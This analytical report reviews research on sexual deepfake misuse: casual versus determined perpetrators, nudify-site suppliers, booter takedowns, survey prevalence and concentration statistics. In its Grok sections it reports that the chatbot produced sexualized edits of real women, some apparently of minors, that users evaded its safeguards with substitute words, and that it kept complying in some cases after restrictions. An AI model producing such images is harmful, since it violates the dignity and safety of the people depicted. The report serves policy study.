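What people say they would do in a made-up scenario can also differ from what they actually do, since some admit to impulses they would never act on and others hide impulses they would act on. People who hold this view can point to *The Development and Validation of the Deepfake Myth Acceptance Scale (DMAS)*, which covers three studies with 1,080 participants. Belief that deepfakes are harmless correlated moderately with both what people said they had already done and what they intended to do.

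A correlation with past behaviour could mean that people adopt the excuse afterwards, but experiments can test whether changing the belief changes their intentions. In *Deepfake/Real Harms*, participants completed a ten-minute exercise that challenged myths such as the idea that a fake is harmless because it is not real. Across three experiments with 1,628 people, the exercise weakened these beliefs and partly reduced intentions to watch, share or create sexual deepfakes. The beliefs therefore probably contribute to the behaviour, but only the effect on watching was still evident at follow-up between a week and a month later.

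For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia in June 2024, all found through a recruitment company. All ten perpetrators had both made and shared sexual deepfakes. Several talked about how easy it was. One, referred to as Luca, found a website through Google and uploaded a picture, and the site generated the deepfake. He made fakes of male friends for bucks' parties and had some printed on T-shirts. Others were curious about what the technology could do, or enjoyed their friends' admiration for a convincing fake.

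Many of them understood that sexual deepfakes could do harm but made an exception for their own. Flynn and colleagues connect this to "techniques of neutralization", a 1957 theory about how people excuse breaking rules they accept. They might say, for instance, that they had no choice, that no one was hurt, or that the victim deserved it. One man belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared a woman's images from OnlyFans, a subscription site. The group decided she was "fair game" because she had put the pictures online herself.

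In Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*, Flynn argues that the new tools give "access and motivation to a broader range of people". *There is nothing fake about the harm*, which quotes some of the same interviewees, describes a "digital drift" in which easy-to-use tools lower the psychological barriers to offending. Both arguments are versions of opportunity theory.

The interviews only partly fit that theory. One man used fake profiles on three dating apps to spread deepfakes of his ex-partner, and avoided any picture that someone could trace to him. Another had been involved with a woman and sent graphic fakes of her to workplace chat groups and to a group that included her adult daughter. These men were angry and put in some effort, so they look more like determined actors. Seven of the ten interviewees had also abused real intimate images, which suggests that deepfake tools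 gave them another method rather than turning them into offenders.

Flynn and colleagues conclude that essentially anyone could become a perpetrator. Their interviews with ten people who agreed to take part, a sample they acknowledge is not representative, cannot establish that or show what proportion of misusers are casual. A police-commissioned survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales suggests that potential misusers differ from the public as a whole. Jacques (2025), in *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual, sexual deepfakes*, reports that people who found sexual deepfakes acceptable were more likely to be men under 45 and to hold misogynistic views.

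*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Of these, 3.2% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual deepfakes. The most common reasons for making them were to experiment with the technology and to show off, and people usually said they shared them for fun. But 22% of those who made them and 26% of those who shared them wanted to destroy the target's reputation.

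This is probably the best evidence that casual motives are common. But if people excuse abuse by calling it a joke, as the psychological claim holds, a survey that asks for their motives will overstate how often they were joking.

### How small harms add up

Suppose ten million people have access to a nudify tool and 3% of them use it on someone once, for a total of 300,000 acts. Suppose also that 100 determined people commit 50 acts each, or 5,000 in total. The determined group does more harm overall only if each of its acts is, on average, more than 60 times as harmful as a casual user's.

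Official records could easily make casual misuse look no more common than determined misuse. If police record 1% of 300,000 casual acts and 60% of 5,000 determined ones, their files will contain 3,000 of each.

Such unequal recording is plausible because harm spread over many victims rarely produces a case that anyone has to deal with. Some victims never learn that a fake exists. One woman in the Australian interviews found out only because a stranger emailed her a link. Three of the 15 victims tried to report the abuse to the police, who took no action. Officers advised one to change her phone number and told another to delete the photo. Other victims were too embarrassed to report it or thought it was not serious enough. By contrast, more than 90% of British victims of motorcycle theft reported it, because they wanted the vehicle back or needed to make an insurance claim.

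Surveys of victims don't rely on police records. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) asked more than 16,000 adults in ten countries about intimate images that someone had made, taken or shared without their consent, and 22.6% reported such abuse. A few mistaken answers couldn't explain a rate that high, although they could seriously distort a rate like 3.2%. But a large number of victims doesn't prove that there are many offenders, because one person can target many others.

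Small harms may also do more damage together than separately. Felson and Clarke give the example of graffiti. One piece does little, but hundreds in a small area could weaken social control and attract more serious crime. This is the much-disputed "broken windows" theory. Sexual deepfakes could have a similar effect on, say, a school, but that is only a guess.

### Severity

Prevalence does not measure how badly each victim suffers. In the example above, the casual group causes more total harm only because of an assumption about harm per act, and nobody has measured whether a determined act is twice as harmful as a casual one or a hundred times as harmful.

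A casual act can cause severe harm. A victim in the Australian study thought the perpetrator had meant his fake as a joke that went too far, but she still had to live with people passing it around. Easy access to a dangerous tool can also make an impulsive act much worse, as when a gun turns a brief loss of temper into a death. Felson and Clarke blame handguns for America's high homicide rate, since burglary and car theft were less common there than in Britain, though that comparison doesn't account for many other differences between the countries.

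For tools that usually harm one person at a time, this is a fairly good answer. A vengeful ex-partner may do far more damage than a bored classmate, but it would be surprising if the average difference were more than 60 to 1. The answer does not work for a weapon that can kill thousands but is hard to make, because few casual misusers will ever manage to use one.

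## The case that a few suppliers equip many casual users

Casual misuse usually depends on someone else having done the difficult work. Luca, the Australian who made fakes of his friends for bucks' parties, needed only a search engine and a photograph because a website's operator had done the rest. On a third view, suppliers like this operator matter most. Many people would misuse a tool if it were easy, but few can build, adapt or maintain one, so most of the harm passes through a small number of suppliers. The same argument applies to the companies that sell stalkerware and the hobbyists who design printable guns.

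Counting end users can easily hide a supplier's role. If ten thousand customers of a nudify site each upload one photograph, they look like ten thousand independent misusers, although one business equipped them all. If a volunteer makes the same images on request, counting the people who made them gives one extremely active person, although ten thousand people chose the victims. The harm is the same in both cases, but it looks widespread or concentrated depending on whether one counts the people who wanted the images or the people who produced them.

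The third view holds only if suppliers are few and enough customers give up when their supplier disappears. If a closed site's customers all move to a rival the next day, their misuse never depended much on that site's operator.

### A request board on 4chan

A board on 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, is one of the few places where researchers can observe suppliers and their customers together. People post photographs there and ask strangers to turn them into sexual deepfakes. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from January to March 2026. Using automated classifiers, they identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, about a third of them videos, and 16,876 requests. Three quarters of the requests targeted people who were not celebrities.

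Only 22.6% of the requests were met. The researchers counted a request as met if the same face appeared in a deepfake in the same thread, which misses some cases where the face is unclear, so the true rate is probably higher. Still, about 13,000 requests in six weeks had no matching response, which is consistent with many people wanting deepfakes and few supplying them. It doesn't show that the people asking had no alternative, because posting a request is free and anyone who got no answer could have tried a cheap nudify site.

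Cui and colleagues identified 61 "active providers", users who posted under a name and contributed at least five deepfakes. These providers posted 4,981 deepfakes, or 20.7% of the total. The most prolific posted 780, about 19 a day. The top ten posted roughly 3,260, or 65% of the group's output and 13.5% of the total.

It is unclear how many people posted the other 79% of the deepfakes, because 91% of posts on the board were anonymous. About 230 people could account for them all if each posted as many as the named providers, who averaged 82, but it would take more than 9,500 people posting two each. The paper concludes that a small group of producers keeps the board going, but its data are also compatible with thousands of people posting a few deepfakes each. Named providers may also be unusual, since people who want a reputation or paying customers have a reason to use a name.

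Providers may have influence beyond their share of the images. Six of the ten most prolific opened threads that invited requests and set rules for them. Some accepted only ordinary people, not celebrities. Others favoured requests that included the woman's name and her relationship to the person asking, which made it easier to connect the image to her. And 17 of the 61 gave technical advice to others, some of whom could presumably become providers themselves.

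Cui and colleagues also argue that providers increase demand. Active providers started the five threads with the most requests, and requests across the board peaked when the most prolific provider opened new threads. People plausibly ask more when they see someone answering. But the peaks would also match if the provider opened threads when the board was already busy.

The providers' motives don't fit neatly into the usual categories either. Many seem to enjoy the admiration of other users, who call them "wizards", and some advertise paid commissions. They misuse the tools repeatedly, but someone who makes hundreds of deepfakes of strangers for praise may not care what happens to any particular victim, unlike a vengeful ex-partner who is determined to hurt one person.

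### Nudify sites and their operators

Commercial suppliers reach far more people. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 nudify sites. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the largest had over 9 million. Most offered a few free images and then charged for more, sometimes as little as $1 each.

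These figures are estimates from the web-analytics company SimilarWeb, not counts of misusers. Someone who visited three sites was probably counted three times, and some visitors must have left without making anything. But the total leaves out bots on messaging apps, sites that ordinary searches did not find, and the 21 of 181 sites that had no traffic data.

Some of the 181 sites share an operator. Registration records did not show the owner of 80% of the domains, so the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for other connections, such as identical site icons, shared contact addresses and matching terms of service. It examined 28 high-traffic sites more closely and found at least 12 clusters of domains that each seemed to have a common operator. Some operators ran several sites aimed at different audiences, which also gave them a backup if one went down. Some of the connections are weak,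 since unrelated customers of a large hosting company can share a server address. The report shows that ownership is more concentrated than the number of sites suggests, but it does not estimate the total number of operators.

The evidence that suppliers work to create demand is stronger here than on 4chan. At least 12 of the sites paid people to bring in customers. One claimed to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40% of revenue. If that is true, referrals brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times in about five months, often with identical text.

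The effect of this promotion is less clear. Social media accounted for only 3.6% of visits to the ten largest sites, and display advertising for 2.7%. Search engines accounted for 25%, and more than half of visits were direct, which usually means someone typed the address or used a bookmark. Many of those direct visitors had presumably visited the sites before. An advertisement may have brought them the first time, but the traffic data can't show that.

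### Downloadable models

Some suppliers distribute deepfake tools as downloadable files. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and hobbyists can adapt one to reproduce a particular person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 of these adapted models on two public hosting sites, nearly all of them on one. People downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. In a detailed check of about 2,000 such models, 96% depicted women.

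On the main site, 2,804 people had uploaded the models, so there were about 5,300 downloads per uploader. One person had uploaded 975 models, but about half had shared only one, which suggests that becoming a supplier was not very hard. A few thousand people is also many more than "a few suppliers" implies, and too many to remove one at a time.

The download figure measures availability better than it measures abuse. Hawkins and colleagues could not observe what anyone did with a model after downloading it. One person can download many models, and a model of an actress can produce an ordinary portrait as well as a sexual image. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude". Those tags probably understate the sexual use, because the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet.

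### What happened after MrDeepFakes closed

If suppliers are a bottleneck, closing a major one should reduce total misuse. The permanent closure of MrDeepFakes in spring 2025 was a chance to test this. It was one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, though fewer than 2,000 people had posted media there. It closed a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April. The act bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The site said it shut down because a critical service provider had cut it off.

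Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other forums (4chan and two unnamed pornography sites) using a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section, they combined other pornographic sections of the same forum into a weighted average that closely matched the deepfake section's activity before the House vote. They used this average to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure. The estimated effect is the difference between that estimate and the deepfake section's actual activity.

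To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis on each of the other sections as if it were the one affected. With 27 sections in all, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 27, or 0.037, which results if the deepfake section departs from its predicted path more sharply than any other.

| Forum and section | What was counted | Average weekly gap after the vote | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
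|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Site A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Site B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |

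None of the sections declined significantly, and several grew. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mostly moved activity to other sites.

The data are much stronger evidence that activity did not decline than that it moved. Growth on Site A started in mid-March, more than a month before the vote. The authors suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to new British rules, but neither would be an effect of the closure. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, which complicates any comparison around those dates. On Site B, some of the growth in posts tagged "AI-generated" may come from a change in labels, since users choose their own tags and the number of posts tagged "celebrities" fell.

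The comparison also has a flaw. The control sections contained ordinary pornography, and AI image and video tools were improving quickly throughout 2025, so deepfake sections might have grown faster than the others even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open. The size of the increase also suggests that the closure was not the only cause. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and Site A alone gained more than five times that weekly number. Former MrDeepFakes users could explain such growth only if they became far more active after they moved.

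So the closure of a famous site didn't noticeably reduce activity elsewhere, and whatever effect it had was small compared with the general growth in deepfakes. The study is less informative about the law, because Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that any of the three forums were taking material down. They observed the law's passage but not its enforcement.

### Police action against booters

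The best measurements of what happens when suppliers are removed come from a different crime, distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic from many machines until it stops working. Services known as booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, and customers need almost no skill. Teenagers have used them to disrupt online school exams and to knock opponents out of video games. This is the arrangement that the third view describes, and police in several countries have spent years trying to break it up.

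In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured the results with a network of decoy machines. Attackers tried to use the decoys in their attacks, which revealed the intended victims. The researchers modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and seasonal patterns such as school holidays, and found five periods when attacks fell well below the expected level. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues used similar data and industry records to study two later waves of seizures. The first five rows of the table come from Collier and colleagues and the last two from Vu and colleagues. The last column multiplies the fall by its duration, so a 30% fall for 13 weeks is equivalent to 3.9 weeks without attacks.

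| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent weeks with no attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a large hacking forum closes its booter market | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| December 2017: a man receives a sentence over the vDOS booter | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| April 2018: police close the Webstresser booter | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| October 2018: an author of the Mirai attack software receives a sentence, alongside other police actions | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
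| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| December 2022: police in several countries seize 49 domains | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most | 1.2–2.4 |
| May 2023: police seize 13 more domains | Minimal | – | About 0 |

Closing a single booter achieved little. The longest-lasting effect came from closing a marketplace where many booters advertised, which made all of them harder to find. The sentencing results are less reliable, since other prominent court cases had no visible effect. Collier and colleagues also identified the falls in attacks first and then matched them to events, so with enough events in the news, some matches could be coincidences. Coincidence is less likely for the Webstresser closure, because attacks on American and German targets fell while attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled. Collier and colleagues attribute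 the Dutch increase to revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

Many booters came back quickly. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), another study of the FBI's seizures, found that one booter was among the world's million most popular sites three days after it lost its domain. Its operator had registered a spare domain six months earlier. The December 2022 operation hit 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Of the 48, 25 returned, typically within a day. All 11 booters that police hit in May 2023 returned, nine of them for the second time.

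The reopened sites had 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones, but attacks returned to normal within about six weeks. Casual customers may have given up while the heaviest users followed their supplier to its new address. Some evidence suggests that many customers were not very resourceful. Three quarters of the internet addresses recorded at a seized site never appeared at another seized one, and only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy that would hide the user's location. But Vu and colleagues did not link attacks to individual customers, so they could not test this explanation.

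Another explanation is that the police missed important suppliers. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge security researchers' blog, reports that two major booters survived both waves and kept operating steadily. Supply was concentrated, since many small booters resell attacks bought from larger ones, and among the seized sites ten wholesalers accounted for 97% of the resale traffic. But a concentrated market is vulnerable only if police can repeatedly reach its main suppliers.

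The operations also led some operators to leave the business and made users more worried about getting caught, partly because the British police had set up fake booters. These changes might reduce attacks too slowly to show up in a measure of the weeks after a seizure. By that measure, total attacks showed no lasting decline.

Warning customers compares surprisingly well with removing suppliers. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for search ads telling people who looked for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues called the reduction lasting, but Vu and colleagues later wrote that it disappeared soon after the ads stopped.

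### Why some suppliers are easier to remove than others

The effect of removing a supplier depends on its market share and on how many of its customers quit rather than switch to a rival. The largest nudify site had about 22% of the visitors to all 181 sites. If it closed and three quarters of its visitors went to a rival, total use would fall by less than 6%. Closing sites one at a time therefore does little to reduce use unless customers are unusually loyal or rivals are hard to find.

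Businesses that many suppliers depend on offer more leverage. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, served about 58% of the nudify sites, and that one registrar had sold 36% of the domain names. It saw no sign that these companies knew what their customers were doing. By refusing service, they could disrupt much of the market at once, but the sites use standard software that operators can quickly move to another provider. The disruption would last only if several providers kept refusing service together.

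Payment is another weak point. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had been paying that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the others may have bought from a different booter, and vDOS probably remained profitable. Still, vDOS lost many customers over a mild inconvenience, much as London Underground passengers stopped cheating ticket machines when it took more work. Many nudify sites have already adapted by displaying familiar card logos but routing the payment through a cryptocurrency intermediary, so the customer barely notices the difference.

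App stores can remove a product without finding its maker. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found such apps in March, but the same searches returned none in June. General photo editors that can do the same thing are harder to exclude because their descriptions don't reveal this ability.

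A supplier that runs its own model has the most control. In the winter of 2025–26, users of X publicly asked Grok, the site's AI chatbot, to undress or otherwise alter women in photographs. Grok's developer, xAI, restricted image editing to paying users on 9 January and added further safeguards on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts asking for changes to a woman's clothing or appearance between November and 1 April. Most were posted in the two weeks or so before 11 January. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok appeared to have stopped complying. News coverage had also peaked in early January, so fading attention probably explains part of the fall.

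None of these measures can recall a file that people have already copied. Of the explicit models that 4chan users shared during Cui and colleagues' study, 63% had at some point disappeared from the site that first hosted them, but all were still available elsewhere. Someone who runs a model at home needs no payment processor, web host or app store. New suppliers can also replace old ones easily, since adapting a model takes little time on a good home computer. In April 2026, Britain made it a crime to supply nudify tools. This may deter companies with an address and a bank account, but the law will be much harder to enforce against an anonymous hobbyist.

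In slides for their study *Booting the booters*, Collier and colleagues recommend targeting the people who maintain a booter's servers, because the work is tedious and low in status but requires some technical skill. These people may be harder to replace than others involved in the service. Arresting a few of them might do more than seizing another domain name, though nobody has tested this directly. The approach would not apply to a downloaded model, which needs no such staff.

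Running a model at home takes more skill than using a nudify site, so closing the sites should stop many casual misusers. They could still ask volunteers on a forum like 4chan, but the volunteers there could not serve nearly as many people. They met about 3,800 requests in 41 days, or 93 a day, while the sites were drawing more than a million visitors a day.

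## Do a few heavy users make most sexual deepfakes?

To find out whether a few heavy users make most sexual deepfakes, researchers need to know how many people have ever made one and what share of the total comes from the most active users. Traffic to nudify sites is a poor guide to who makes them, since a visitor may return many times or leave without uploading anything. Surveys provide a rough estimate of how many people have made one. Measuring the share made by the most active users requires records that link images to individual users, and the best of these come from X, where people made their requests to Grok in public.

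### How many people admit it

The largest survey, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. Of these, 1.8% said they had created, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography, and 2.2% said someone had done this to them. The later three-country survey by several of the same researchers, in which many respondents called their fakes a joke, put the figure for perpetrators at 3.2%. Thorn, a child-safety organization, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Only 24 of them, or 2%, said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else, while 6% said they had been the target of one.

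These percentages look comparable, but each survey counted something different.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted as misuse | Admitted it | Had been targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults, ten countries | Creating, sharing or threatening to share a deepfake video | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Three-country survey, as Hedrih reports it | 7,231 adults | Creating, sharing or threatening to share an AI-made sexual photo or video | 3.2% | – |
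| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13–20, United States | Creating a deepfake nude of someone else | 2% | 6% |

The 2023 survey used the narrowest definition. It asked first about digitally altered images, then whether the image was a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who had used a nudify app to turn a colleague's photograph into a fake still image would have been excluded at the second step. The later survey included photographs. Thorn asked only about making fakes, not sharing other people's, but it included minors. Both surveys of adults counted only what people had done since turning 18.

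The difference between 1.8% and 3.2% is therefore weak evidence that misuse grew. In the United States the figure was 2.6% both times, despite the broader definition in the second survey. Australia's rose from 2.4% to 3.5%. Britain had by far the highest rate in the later survey, at 6.1%, and was not in the earlier one, which did include Belgium, at 0.3%. The two surveys also recruited people through different companies. (The three national samples in the later survey were about the same size, so a simple average of their rates would be 4.1%. The published 3.2% fits an average weighted by population, in which Americans count for most.)

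If the American figure is right, roughly seven million adults there have done this at least once. That is too many people to usefully call them all determined actors. But the figure is low enough that mistaken or mischievous answers could noticeably affect it. If 1% of respondents wrongly said yes, their answers would make up more than a third of the figure.

The surveys provide much less information about repetition. In 2023, 1.0% of respondents said they had created a deepfake, 1.0% had threatened to share one, and 0.7% had shared one. These add up to 2.7%, although only 1.8% reported any of the three, so between a quarter and a half of that 1.8% must have done more than one. But someone who makes one fake and sends it to a friend has done two of the three, and few people would call that heavy use. The later survey asked people how many times they had done each thing, which is more useful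 here, but its headline results are shares of people, not counts of how often they did it.

Comparing victims with perpetrators gives another indirect clue. Thorn's respondents were three times as likely to say they had been a target as to say they had made a fake. In the ten-country survey the two rates were closer, except for sharing, where 1.3% said someone had shared a deepfake of them and 0.7% said they had shared one. Such gaps could mean that a typical perpetrator has several victims, which would support the heavy-user view. They could also mean that people don't like to confess or, among Thorn's teenagers, that many perpetrators were too old for the survey. Victims may also be undercounted, because they can report only the fakes they know about, and 27% of the young people who had made one told Thorn they never shared it.

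### The Grok episode

Grok became part of X in December 2024, and users can now use it in public threads. xAI added image editing in December 2025, and a wave of requests to undress women followed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualized images of real people in the following weeks, some showing minors. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026.

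The episode is a good test of the casual-misuse view because it removed almost all the remaining effort. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that were previously needed: find a suitable tool, find and upload a picture of the target, generate the fake in private, and post it somewhere else. On X, one public reply could replace all four steps, since the photograph was often already in the thread and Grok posted the result underneath it.

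If effort had been holding casual misusers back, many should have appeared once less effort was needed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 428,000 requests over five months, most of them in early January, which suggests that they did. But a count of posts can't show whether they came from 400,000 people or from a few thousand heavy users.

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology can say more because they recorded which account made each request. X turned down their application for data, so they set up ten accounts that opened Grok's public replies page at random times each day and saved the twenty or so most recent conversations. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected just over two million conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the images from 50,041 were still available for analysis.

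An AI model then flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. One of the researchers checked them all by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with usable images. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and leaving them out lowers the rate to 2.94%.

Not all of the images were nudes. About 60% of the confirmed requests were for more revealing clothing or more exposed skin, 54% were for a sexualized outfit such as a bunny suit, and 42% were to remove clothes or otherwise increase nudity. Most requests combined several of these changes. Three researchers who independently labelled a sample of 200 conversations agreed most of the time but sometimes differed over whether a picture was intimate, so another team might have confirmed a somewhat different number of requests.

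All of this happened after xAI introduced restrictions in January 2026. Grok had appeared to stop complying by March, but the Delft data show that it still complied in some cases throughout the study.

### One-time and repeat users on X

During the study, 19,998 accounts asked Grok for an image, and 839 of them (4.2%) accounted for the 1,526 confirmed cases. The table divides these accounts by how often they appeared. The middle row is the published totals minus the other two groups.

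| Accounts | Number | Share of accounts | Cases | Share of cases | Cases per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmed case | 669 | 79.7% | 669 | 43.8% | 1 |
| Two or more, outside the top nine | 161 | 19.2% | 548 | 35.9% | 3.4 |
| Nine most active | 9 | 1.1% | 309 | 20.2% | 34.3 |
| All | 839 | 100% | 1,526 | 100% | 1.8 |

Four out of five accounts appeared only once. The other 170 were responsible for 56.2% of the cases, and nine of those were responsible for a fifth of all cases. Misuse was concentrated, but less so than in the invented population at the start of this report, where a fifth of the misusers committed 80% of the acts.

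The 56.2% includes each repeat misuser's first case. Only 687 cases, or 45%, were someone's second or later case, so even a perfect ban after each person's first recorded case would have prevented fewer than half of the cases.

Misuse looks much more concentrated if the denominator includes everyone who asked Grok for images, not just the misusers. The nine busiest accounts are 1.1% of the misusers but less than 0.05% of the people who asked for images. The Gini coefficient is about 0.4 among misusers, calculated from the table, and 0.97 among all image requesters.

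The top of the distribution looks heavy-tailed. In a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the most active fraction q of accounts holds a share q^(1−1/a) of the cases. If the most active fifth holds 56%, a is about 1.57, and the top 1.1% should hold about 19%. They actually held 20.2%. Two points are far too few to establish a power law. But if the exponent is about 1.57, the share held by the busiest few accounts would vary a lot between samples, and another five weeks might easily have given 12% or 30%.

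### Why a sample of conversations hides repetition

The researchers caught only some of Grok's conversations, and nobody outside the company knows what fraction. This makes repeat misusers look like one-time misusers. If the sample contains a random fraction f of all requests, someone who made k of them appears exactly once with probability

k × f × (1 − f)^(k−1)

and at least once with probability

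1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose that 2,049 people each made exactly five successful requests, and that the researchers caught a tenth of those requests. Each person would then have a 41% chance of appearing in the data at all and a 33% chance of appearing exactly once. About 839 people would appear, 80% of them only once. The first row of the table would look almost the same as it does now, even though everyone had misused the tool five times.

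The real population can't be like that, because nobody in such a population could have appeared more than five times. But the example shows that any of the 669 people who appeared once may also be a repeat misuser. Anyone who appeared at least twice certainly is one, so 56.2% is the minimum share of sampled cases that came from repeat misusers.

The proportion of people who repeat is harder to estimate because the records also miss most one-time misusers, as in the invented population. If the sample included a tenth of requests, the nine busiest accounts would have made about 340 fakes each, or nine a day for five weeks.

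The short period hides more repetition, as it did with the burglary records. So does counting accounts, since one person can have several.

Other features of the study probably exaggerate concentration, at least compared with the peak of the episode. By February only paying users were supposed to be able to make images through the Grok account, and casual users are less likely to subscribe than frequent ones. The study also counted only successful requests. An earlier audit of 43 incidents, which Fontana and colleagues cite, found people using substitute words to get around Grok's safeguards, and frequent users have had more chances to learn which words work. Concentration may have been considerably lower in early January, when anyone could make requests and Grok usually fulfilled them. The Delft team could not check this because it has no data from before the restrictions.

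### Paid requests on Civitai

Researchers have measured how concentrated both deepfake requests and ordinary requests are on Civitai, a site where people share AI models and images, so the two can be compared. The site hosted nearly all of the downloadable likeness models mentioned in the previous section. It also lets users post "bounties", in which they describe something they want and offer a reward for others to make it. The average reward was about $5 or $6.

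*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025. It identifies 323 that asked for a real person's likeness. Of these, 289 targeted women, and most targets were actors. Civitai banned such requests in August 2024, but users kept posting them.

The next table compares the concentration of these requests with that of the other bounties, the Grok cases, and crimes in the review of 73 offender studies described earlier. The coefficient for Grok is slightly too low because it ignores differences within each of the three groups of accounts.

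| People | What they did | Share from the most active 20% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok users with a confirmed case | Sexual deepfakes | 56% | About 0.4 |
| Civitai requesters | Requests for a real person's likeness | 56% | 0.45 |
| Civitai requesters | Safe-for-work requests | 53% | 0.41 |
| Civitai requesters | Explicit requests | 49% | 0.37 |
| Offenders in the review | Crimes | 58% | – |

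Requests for real people were a little more concentrated than the rest, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that platforms could use frequent requests as a signal for review. But the Gini coefficients differ by only 0.04, and with only 323 requests, that gap could easily be due to who happened to be using the site. The categories also overlap, since a safe-for-work request for an actress counts in two rows.

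Ghosh and colleagues use "deepfake" for any synthetic image of a real person, and they classified only 24 of the 323 requests as explicit. The 56% figure is therefore weak evidence about sexual deepfakes in particular. More than 24 requests probably had a sexual purpose, however. Most bounties asked for a small add-on that lets an image model generate something new, such as a particular face. Someone who requests an add-on with an innocent description can later use it to make sexual images, and so can anyone else who downloads it.

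### Determination or ordinary inequality

The figures above are a reason to doubt that concentration by itself shows determination, even when one person makes dozens of sexual deepfakes in five weeks. Commissions for safe-for-work pictures on Civitai, most often of fictional characters, were about as concentrated among heavy users as sexual deepfakes made with Grok. Explicit requests were the least concentrated of all. Wherever people can do something as often as they like, some do it far more than others, because they have more free time, enjoy it more, or have got into the habit.

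Sharing of fake news was far more concentrated than activity in any group in the table, and researchers still could not tell whether most of the supersharers had a purpose beyond sharing. Use of deepfake tools is about as unequal as one would expect of an ordinary hobby or ordinary crime. Showing that the busiest users are determined actors would take other evidence, such as users returning repeatedly to the same victim or moving to another tool when Grok refuses. The Delft study did not follow users to other sites. It identified many of the public figures in the images, and the two most frequent targets each appeared in only 28 of the 1,526 conversations. This rules out a campaign against one or two celebrities, but it doesn't show whether any single account was fixated on someone.

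First-hand accounts suggest that heavy use can be compulsive. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analysed 134 Reddit posts by perpetrators, victims and people who had discovered someone else's deepfakes. One man, who would count as a heavy user by any measure, wrote that he was addicted to making sexual images of his female friends and no longer watched ordinary pornography. His post was about his own excitement and gave no sign that he wanted to hurt the women. Another man had made a fake of a woman he liked, kept it to himself, deleted it and felt intense guilt. Neither man resembles someone who plans to do harm. But people choose what to confess on Reddit, and someone who wants revenge may have no reason to post about it.

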